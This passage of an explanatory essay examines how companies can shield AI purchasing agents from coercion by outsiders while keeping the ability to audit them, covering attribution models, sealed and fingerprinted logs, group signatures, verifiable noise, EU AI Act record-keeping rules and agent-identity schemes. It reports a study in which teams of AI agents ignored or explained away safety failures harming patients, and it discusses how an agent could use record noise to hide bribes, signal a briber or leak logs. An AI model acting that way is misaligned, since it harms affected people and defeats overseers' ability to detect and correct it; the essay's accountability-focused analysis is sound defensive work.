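Companies usually know more than bidders, because they can read their agents' logs. But regulators, shareholders and customers often see only the outcome, and they may also be entitled to an explanation.

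### Blaming someone in particular

Election researchers have a minimum standard for blame called *individual accountability*, which is the ability to name at least one responsible party when something goes wrong. In the framework that Küsters and Müller describe, a judge examines an election and states who broke the rules. Anyone can be the judge, since the evidence is usually public, but the judge must almost never accuse an innocent party.

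Suppose an election produces a wrong result. A judge provides individual accountability by showing that a particular trustee cheated, or that all the trustees did, but not by showing only that the culprit was one of the voters, or the bulletin board, or all the trustees together. Küsters and Müller consider this weaker verdict too weak to be useful because it has "no real consequences for any party". Nobody can punish the culprit, or exclude it and rerun the election.

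If a company sees only the pooled total for 65 agents and one of them buys something it shouldn't, the company can't tell which one did it. Random noise has a similar effect with a single agent, since either the agent or the noise could have caused a bad result.

Secret choices don't always prevent accountability. In sElect, an online voting system that Küsters and Müller discuss, a series of servers shuffles the votes to hide who cast them. Each voter's device keeps enough information to follow its own ballot through the servers, so if the ballot goes missing, the device can prove which servers misbehaved. This works because the system can expose what the servers do without revealing how anyone voted. With a purchasing agent, however, the company needs to hold the agent accountable for the same choice it wants to hide from a bidder.

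### When several agents could be to blame

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, examine what happens when an overseer has several suspects. They wrote about cyberwarfare, but their model could also describe a company with several agents, or several vendors that supply them. It has one defender and any number of possible attackers:

1. At most one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it.
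2. The defender sees a signal that gives imperfect evidence of whether someone attacked and who it was.
3. The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone.

The defender gains from punishing an attacker and loses from punishing an innocent party, so it punishes only when it is sure enough of guilt. A potential attacker weighs the gain from attacking against the increase in its chance of being punished. That increase can't exceed d, so the earlier condition for threats also applies here, with the legitimate side now making the threat.

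The signal can mislead the defender by suggesting an attack when there was none (a false alarm), failing to reveal a real attack, or pointing to the wrong attacker.

When there are several suspects, an agent that attacks more often draws suspicion away from the others. Suppose a company knows that one of two agents leaked a document, and shuts down any agent that it thinks is at least 40% likely to be responsible. If both agents leak equally often, each is 50% likely to be responsible, and the company shuts down both. If the first agent starts leaking three times as often as the second, the probabilities become 75% and 25%. The second agent can now leak without being shut down, which gives it a reason to leak more often.

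Baliga and colleagues prove that this process doesn't escalate without limit. Suspicion depends on how often each attacker attacks relative to the others, so an attacker whose attacks increase faster than everyone else's draws suspicion back to itself. The model always has exactly one equilibrium. But a defender who concentrates on the worst offender gives the others cover. As an example, Baliga and colleagues cite American officials' claim that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

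### Can better evidence make things worse?

Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in the defender's evidence never increase attacks, while others can.

| Change in the evidence | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks, with the culprit always clear | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks, with culprits as easy to identify as before | Never increases them |
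| Missing an attack entirely instead of getting a clue too weak to justify punishing the culprit | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify | Can increase them |
| Getting stronger proof of attacks that the defender already punished | Can increase them |

Their example of hard-to-identify culprits has two attackers, here called A and B, and a defender who punishes only when more than 75% sure who attacked. The table shows the chance of each signal after an attack.

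| | No signal | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks, original detection | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A attacks, better detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B attacks | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, A takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and B takes 50%. After signal 1, A is 76% likely to be guilty, and after signal 2, B is certain to be, so the defender punishes after both. With better detection, the defender never misses an attack by A, but signal 2 can now come from either attacker, so the defender stops punishing after it. B then attacks at every opportunity. This makes signal 1 weaker evidence against A, so the defender stops punishing after that signal too, and both attackers always attack. The defender is worse off, even though the d between an attack by A and no attack has risen from 0.67 to 1.

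A second example has only one attacker. A warning sign appears after 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there was no attack. The attacker attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. The defender then learns to recognize code that proves the attacker's guilt, but finds it after only a quarter of attacks. When the warning sign appears without the code, it looks more like a false alarm, so the defender punishes it less often. The attacker now attacks at a third of its opportunities, although d is 0.5 in both cases. So d alone doesn't determine how much an overseer loses, because an overseer that wants to avoid punishing the innocent also needs to be confident about who did it.

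The four defenses cause the same kinds of error for an overseer who sees only outcomes as they do for a coercer. Decoys and random noise in the records cause false alarms. Pooling and random delays make it harder to tell which agent acted. Clues too weak to justify punishing the responsible agent can leave the overseer worse off than no clues, because they also weaken the case against other agents.

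By fixing its penalties in advance, the company can recover some of what it loses. In the second example, it could commit to punishing every warning sign as often as before, whether or not it finds the code. Baliga and colleagues prove that the best such commitment never leads to more attacks than deciding afterwards. When evidence is especially ambiguous, though, the defender may do better to commit to punishing less than it otherwise would. It should be stricter with attackers who are easy to identify or likely to respond to punishment, even if they aren't the most aggressive.

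A milder penalty can also backfire, because an unsure defender may use it instead of a severe one. Sending a manager to a training seminar when a complaint may be false has this drawback.

All these results assume that attackers care about punishment. A vendor that could lose a contract probably does, but it is less clear whether an AI agent cares about being shut down or retrained. Retraining can still fix an agent that doesn't care, if the company knows which agent to retrain.

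### Do AI agents take less responsibility in teams?

A team of agents can fail to take responsibility even when an overseer can see everything they do. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. They gave the agents three kinds of work:

- In the first task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible on the data they had.
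- In the second, they built a news recommender that had to attract 5 million views while keeping misinformation to 5% of its top 50 articles. This was also impossible.
- The third was a set of ten consulting proposals, on subjects ranging from factory waste to evading sanctions.

For the two programming tasks, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Srinivasan and colleagues then measured how much each program favored safety over the business goal. On the sepsis task, the safety score was the share of cases caught. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, scored 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

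On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. On the consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and generally smaller for the others. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people in a group each do less to prevent harm than they would alone. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, found that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. When agents found a problem outside their own part of the program, they sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

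The next table covers the sepsis task. The middle column shows how much better each arrangement scored than an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that advantage disappears after accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score (percentage points) | Share explained by the three behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
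| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

Only the combination of the safety lead and the safety document worked reliably. The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document didn't lead to more testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each coder more cautious. The group chat helped some models, but having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety wasn't enough.

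The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker on the recommender task, where the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The 84% figure also comes from a statistical association. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgments. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to limit this influence by requiring the model to quote the transcript for every behavior it recorded.

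These experiments are about shared responsibility. Nobody threatened the agents or tried to hide which of them had acted, and the researchers could read every transcript. But the experiments suggest that pooling may have another drawback. If a company divides a decision among several agents to protect them from threats, each agent may check the result less carefully, even if the company can see what each one did.

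The safety lead also creates a problem for pooling, because a coercer would most like to threaten the agent with authority over the final result. A company could hide the lead's identity from outsiders, but it would need to keep its own reliable record of who the lead is.

### What do record-keeping laws require?

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require systems classified as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system's operation traceable enough for its purpose, and help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 applies the same rule to deployers, the organizations that use the systems, and also requires them to monitor how the systems operate.

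These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive areas, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For the regulated products, the Commission can also limit some duties, including logging, where other EU laws provide equal protection.

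The rules may not cover the purchasing agent. The law firm Arthur Cox's list of sensitive areas includes employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary purchasing. The rules are more likely to cover an agent that screens job applicants, and a company probably couldn't avoid them by dividing the screening among several agents. According to the AI governance company Enzai, the Commission's draft guidelines treat agents as one high-risk system if their linked actions serve a single high-risk purpose.

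The Act's logging rules don't mention deliberate noise, so how they apply to it is a matter of interpretation. They would probably rule out:

- a log with random errors or decoys that the company itself can't identify;
- a log that records only a pool's combined result, if investigators need to know which agent acted;
- an arrangement in which the agent decides which of its actions to log.

The logging rules cover what providers and deployers record but don't require them to publish it. A company could therefore keep an exact log and give outsiders only delayed, noisy or combined information. It couldn't hide its use of AI altogether, because *Article 26* requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system in one of the sensitive areas makes or assists decisions about them. Other laws may also restrict how a company obscures which agent acted. Decoy orders, for instance, could break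 contract or fraud law.

After a serious incident, a provider can't wait until it is certain of the cause before reporting, even if noise makes the cause hard to establish. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider finds a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. Article 73(6) also forbids the provider to alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. Changing the noise settings might count as such an alteration.

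Even an exact log may leave out what an overseer needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically cover events such as inputs, outputs and tool calls, while many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. In the case of the sepsis teams, for example, a log could show that nobody tested the complete program, but not whether anyone was responsible for testing it.

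### Who may add noise?

The main argument against letting agents add noise is that an overseer can't tell why they did it. An honest agent that blurs the record to protect itself from a bidder leaves the same evidence as a corrupt one that does so to hide a bribe. If the company allows agents to add noise, it learns nothing from a blurred record, but if it forbids this, any unauthorized blurring is a reason to investigate. An agent that wants a bribe could also use any noise it controls to identify itself to the briber.

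There are also reasons to give the agent some discretion. It may be the first to learn of a threat and have only minutes to respond. The person who would have to approve the noise may be the one making the threat, like the corrupt managers in the research on whistleblowing. The workers in the Bangladesh survey would have had less protection if a supervisor could have turned off the noise.

A company can deal with both problems by approving the noise in advance. It could, for example, route all routine orders through the distributor, or tell the agent to do so whenever it receives a threat and to report the threat at the same time. The agent can then respond immediately, using a method the company chose, and the company knows when the agent used it. The report should go to someone outside the agent's usual chain of command, in case the threat came from someone in that chain.

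An auditor can check noise that follows a documented rule. Suppose the company randomly alters one in ten of its purchasing records before publishing them, and discloses that rate. An auditor who compares 400 published records with the actual deliveries should find about 40 alterations, give or take 6. If the agent has altered another 20 to hide orders it took bribes for, the auditor should find about 60. An auditor who investigates whenever there are more than 50 would catch this agent about 94% of the time, and wrongly suspect an honest one about 4% of the time. If the agent had chosen the noise rate itself, the auditor would not know how many alterations to expect.

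This check can show that something is wrong, but not which of the 60 alterations the agent made. To identify those, the company would need a record of the noise, perhaps sealed until an investigation.

The company can abuse noise too. A firm that has paid bribes could add noise to its purchasing records and claim to be protecting its agent from coercion. Its regulators and shareholders would then have as much trouble telling protection from concealment as the company has with its agent. The company therefore needs to document the noise for them as well, including its purpose, rate, the records it affects and who approved it. The purchasing department shouldn't approve it, since the noise would also make that department's misconduct harder to find.

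## Can overseers keep a clear view that a coercer lacks?

A company can show outsiders a blurred version of what its agent did and keep an exact record for itself. Take the distributor that holds each order for a random time before showing it to the supplier. The purchasing agent orders the bidder's product at 9:00, the distributor's software draws a delay of 6 hours and 20 minutes, and the bidder sees an order at 15:20. A sealed log would hold the agent's choice, the time of the order and the delay. If delays average 9.5 hours, d is still 0.1 for a bidder trying to tell this agent's order from one placed an hour later. For anyone who can open the log, d is 1. (Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

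The log also helps the auditor who found 60 altered purchasing records where the announced rule should have produced about 40. If the log holds the true choice and the random draw behind each record, the auditor can rerun the rule. The 20 alterations that the agent made to hide its bribes won't match any draw.

### Sealing the log

Anyone who can rewrite the log can hide misconduct, so the company should publish a commitment to each entry as soon as it records it. A commitment is a fingerprint calculated from the entry and a secret random number. Nobody can find a different entry that gives the same fingerprint, so later changes can be detected, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal the entry. If the fingerprint were calculated from the entry alone, a bidder could calculate the fingerprints of the few possible entries and see which one matches.

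Separate logging software should pick the random number and keep it secret from the agent, which could otherwise use it to prove its choice to a briber. The company should also publish one fingerprint of the whole log every day, even if the agent ordered nothing, so that the timing of the fingerprints doesn't reveal when the agent placed orders.

The software company Traefik Labs announced a product with a similar structure in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026), the product sends fingerprints of an agent's activity records to a log that outside witnesses can check, while the records stay in the customer's own storage. The witnesses can detect rewritten history even if the customer controls the log and its signing key. They can't tell whether an entry was true, so an auditor still has to compare the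 log with deliveries and payments.

### Signing for a group

Cryptographers introduced *group signatures* in 1991. Any member of a group can sign a message on the group's behalf, and the recipient can check that a member signed it but can't tell which one. An appointed *opener* can identify the signer if there is a dispute. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) describes another property, framing resistance, which means that even the group's manager can't produce a signature that implicates someone who didn't sign.

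The 65 customers' agents could sign their orders this way. The bidder would know that each order came from a genuine customer, and the opener could trace one that turned out to be fraudulent. But the signature hides only the customer's name. An unusual order can still identify them, and the distributor still needs a delivery address.

*Ring signatures* have no opener, so nobody can identify the signer. They suit whistleblowers, but a company whose agents used them could no longer hold individual agents accountable.

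A single opener has a lot of power. In *Short Threshold Dynamic Group Signatures*, Camenisch, Drijvers and colleagues (2020) divide the role among several people, so that a set number of them, such as three out of five, must cooperate to identify a signer. A company could protect the key to a sealed log in the same way.

### Proving that the noise is honest

A publisher that adds secret noise to a figure can falsify the figure and blame the noise. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call this "a perfect alibi". Their solution lets an auditor check the noise without seeing it. For a published count, it works roughly like this:

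1. The publisher secretly flips a number of coins, recording each as 0 or 1, and publishes a commitment to each result.
2. For each secret coin, the publisher and the auditor draw a public one together. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides the coin. One honest participant is enough to make it fair.
3. Wherever the public coin is 1, the publisher reverses the secret result.
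4. The publisher adds the final results to the true count and publishes the total. The commitments can be added up without opening them, which lets the auditor check the total.

The publisher commits to its secret coins before it sees the public ones, so it can't choose the noise. The auditor never sees the secret coins and so can't subtract the noise. The publisher also proves that every secret coin is a 0 or a 1, using *zero-knowledge proofs*, which reveal nothing except that a statement is true.

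The coins serve the same purpose as other customers in a pool. With 64 coins, d is 0.1 for a one-unit difference in the count. Differential privacy requires many more. By Biswas and Cormode's rule, an ε of 0.2 takes about 36,000 coins if the guarantee may fail by one part in a million. The published count would then typically be off by about 95. Both versions suit published purchasing statistics better than a supplier's sales, because a supplier knows how many units it shipped.

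An auditor with access to the sealed log could look up the coins. The proofs are useful when the auditor might also come under pressure, because an auditor who has never seen the noise can't reveal it. However, the proofs rely on limits to computing power. Biswas and Cormode prove that if both sides had unlimited computing power, either the publisher could cheat or the observer could uncover what the noise was hiding.

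### Changing a choice in secret

*DeVoS* (Müller, Pejó and Pryvalov, 2024) presents an online voting system in which a coerced voter can later replace the vote without observers noticing. Each voter has a row of encrypted ballots that starts with an abstention. At the end of each short interval in the voting period, a posting trustee like the one in KTV-Helios adds one ballot to every row. The trustee adds the voter's new ballot if there is one, and otherwise a dummy made by re-encrypting the voter's previous ballot. Only the last ballot in each row counts.

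As in KTV-Helios, each ballot carries a proof that stops the trustee from slipping in a vote but doesn't reveal which ballots are dummies. Voters can also check that their own new ballots appeared. A corrupt trustee therefore can't change a vote, though it can reveal who voted and when. Müller and colleagues don't know how to divide this trust among several parties. The system also prevents the forced abstention that KTV-Helios allows, because there is only one valid way to abstain and it leaves no distinctive mark. The dummies take little computation, since one thread on a standard laptop can make 10,000 a minute in a three-candidate election.

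In one version, the public board shows only commitments that no amount of computing power can open, and the encrypted ballots go to a secret board that only the officials who count the votes can read. This is close to what the company wants. But the company needs to read its agent's individual choice, which nobody should do with a vote in an election, so it would have to hold the decryption key itself.

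An agent could use such a system to order from the bidder while the bidder watches, then switch to the rival before the distributor's cutoff. It would need some unobserved time between the two orders and a pool of other customers to hide the lost sale. DeVoS doesn't stop a willing agent from proving its choice, because a voter who votes in the last interval can prove the vote to a buyer by extracting the random numbers used to encrypt it.

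| Design | What outsiders see | What overseers can learn | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | Blurred results and fingerprints | Every choice and random draw | The key-holder and the logging software |
| Group signature | That some member signed | Who signed | The opener |
| Threshold opening | That some member signed | Who signed, if enough key-holders agree | Enough of the key-holders to prevent improper opening |
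| Verifiable noise | A noisy total | Whether the noise followed the rule | The publisher, to keep the data secret |
| DeVoS | One new ballot per voter in each interval | The correct election result | The posting trustee and vote counters, to protect coerced voters |

### Can outsiders read an agent's trail?

These designs won't help if an agent has to identify itself to everyone it deals with. Most recent proposals for agent identity aim to make actions traceable, but they differ in who can trace them.

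Some proposals leave the agents' logs inside the company. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a NIST project on agents that work within organizations. They ask how to make logs tamper-proof and tie each action to a person's authorization, but not how to keep outsiders from reading the logs. In October NIST followed up with ten principles that also cover consumer uses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it and leave a trail that it can't alter. Current standards don't meet all ten principles.

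Existing practice often hides information from the overseer rather than from a potential coercer. The OpenID Foundation (2026) warns that an agent using an employee's login looks exactly like that employee in every audit log. The company then can't tell which of them placed an order, while the supplier still sees the order.

Other proposals give outsiders a clearer view. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes credentials that link an agent to its owner and create an auditable chain back to a person. Anyone who receives the full chain can follow it. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), agents sign their actions with keys tied to public identifiers. The signatures are proof the agents can't later deny, which is the kind of receipt a vote buyer would pay for. *AgentDID* (2026) lets one agent question another about its current state, including its workload. If the questioner works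 for the bidder, the answers could reveal what the purchasing agent is doing.

Sellers want to recognize agents too. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, and Amazon's terms now require agents to identify themselves in their web requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. An agent can meet a rule like this without naming its owner. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can check that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it, but worries that shared identifiers would still let services connect a person's activities.

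*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal closest to a sealed log, a Chinese national system scheduled to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security checks an owner's identity and gives the State Information Center a reference number instead of a name. The Center links that number to the owner's agents, so neither agency alone can match an agent to its owner. Businesses learn only that an agent has a verified owner. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to compel both agencies.

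The system hides owners from businesses, but not what their agents do. Each agent has a permanent public identifier, and services record its calls, so services that share records can follow it. A bidder could use the identifier to threaten an agent and check whether it obeyed. The content of an agent's calls may also reveal its owner, as He and colleagues acknowledge, for example when the agent trades one firm's inventory. Overseers also have an imperfect view, because a parent agent can share its key with the agents it creates, and a trace then leads to the whole cluster instead of the agent that acted.

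He and his colleagues built the system and help run it. They wrote their account before it launched, so the account offers no evidence of how well the separation works in practice.

### Pressure on the key-holder

A bidder who can't tell what the agent chose can threaten whoever holds the key to the log. The bidder can easily check whether the key-holder obeyed, because the bidder either gets the entry or doesn't. The fingerprints make this worse by letting the bidder verify that the entry is genuine. Some group signatures have the same problem. In *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025), the opener can prove to a judge that it has named the right member, and a coercer could demand that proof. A deniable proof would let the key-holder give the bidder a false answer.

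A company therefore gains from a sealed log only if the key-holder is harder to threaten than the agent. An outside audit firm that does no business with the bidder might qualify. Dividing the key among several holders also helps. Suppose each key-holder has a 10% chance of giving in to a coercer and a 10% chance of being unavailable when the company has a legitimate reason to open the log.

| Key-holders needed | Chance that a coercer opens the log | Chance that the company can't open it |
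|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the key-holders act independently. Five employees with the same boss don't act independently, and neither do five copies of one AI model. A court order can also compel all the key-holders at once. The two Chinese agencies belong to one state, which can lawfully compel both, and no technical barrier would stop an improper request, according to He and colleagues. Each agency can log its own part of a trace, but nobody can currently combine the two logs, so systematic abuse would be hard to detect. An investigation that works properly can still identify the wrong person if someone paid or coerced the registered owner to act as a front.

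Leaks matter even if they are unlikely. If the log reaches the bidder with probability q, and d would otherwise be d₀, then

d = q + (1 − q) × d₀.

The table assumes a 1% chance of a leak each month, a d₀ of 0.1, and a bidder who would carry out the threat whenever the log leaked.

| How long the company keeps the log | Chance of a leak | d | Smallest threat that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 0% | 0.10 | 100 |
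| 6 months | 6% | 0.15 | 65 |
| 2 years | 21% | 0.29 | 34 |
| 10 years | 70% | 0.73 | 14 |

A company should therefore delete entries once it no longer needs them, although the EU's rules for high-risk systems will generally require it to keep logs for at least six months.

The possibility of a leak is even more useful to a briber, who could promise the agent a reward payable only if a leaked log shows that it obeyed. If the chance of a leak were 1%, the briber would have to promise 1,000 but would expect to pay only 10. The agent would have to trust the briber to pay, perhaps years later. The agent would also have a reason to leak the log, so it shouldn't have access to the key.

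### Acting on what the log shows

The company can also reveal what is in the log by acting on it. In the whistleblowing model, an employer who investigates only after complaints reveals who complained. Suppose the purchasing agent logs every threat, and the company stops inviting a bidder to compete as soon as it reads that the bidder made one. The bidder then knows that the agent reported the threat.

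To hide this with random responses, the company would have to exclude many bidders its agent hadn't reported. If it excluded half of the reported bidders, it would have to exclude 40% of the others to keep d at 0.1. It would do better to wait for an annual review at which it drops several suppliers anyway, or to respond in ways bidders can't see, such as having a second person approve large orders. Some responses can't wait, though. If the company goes to the police about a serious threat, the bidder may well guess how the police found out, and the company then needs to protect the agent and itself in other ways.

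### Full records, random audits or totals

An overseer can also limit what it can learn, which leaves less for a coercer to extract. For example, the company could seal every entry, open a random tenth, and destroy the keys to the rest. It should choose which entries to open after the agent has acted, using a joint draw like the one for public coins, so that nobody can predict or influence the choice.

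The table compares three levels of access in the case of the software vendor that could earn 10 per order by secretly steering the agent to a favored supplier. In the last row, the company sees only the total for a pool of 65 customers and can't predict the other 64.

| What the company can see | Smallest fine that deters steering | Orders needed to detect a vendor that steers every order, with a 5% chance of missing it | Can it explain a particular incident? |
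|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| A random tenth of entries | 100 | 29 | One time in ten |
| Totals only | About 100 | About 170 | No |

Random audits and totals require about the same fine, but audits provide much better evidence. An opened entry shows for certain what the agent chose, so the company won't fine an honest vendor by mistake. With totals, it would wrongly suspect an honest vendor 5% of the time.

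Overseers who see only totals have the least to give a coercer. Biswas and Cormode describe a version of their system in which each person splits their data into random-looking shares and sends one to each of two or more servers. The servers calculate a noisy total together, and no single server can read anyone's data. A coercer therefore has no key-holder to threaten, but could still try to corrupt all the servers.

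Random audits suit routine restocking, where there are many orders and a single bad one does little damage. They don't suit an agent that releases software or approves medical treatment, because there is a 90% chance that the company would have destroyed the entry it needed after a serious failure. For those decisions, the company has to keep the full record and protect the people who can open it.
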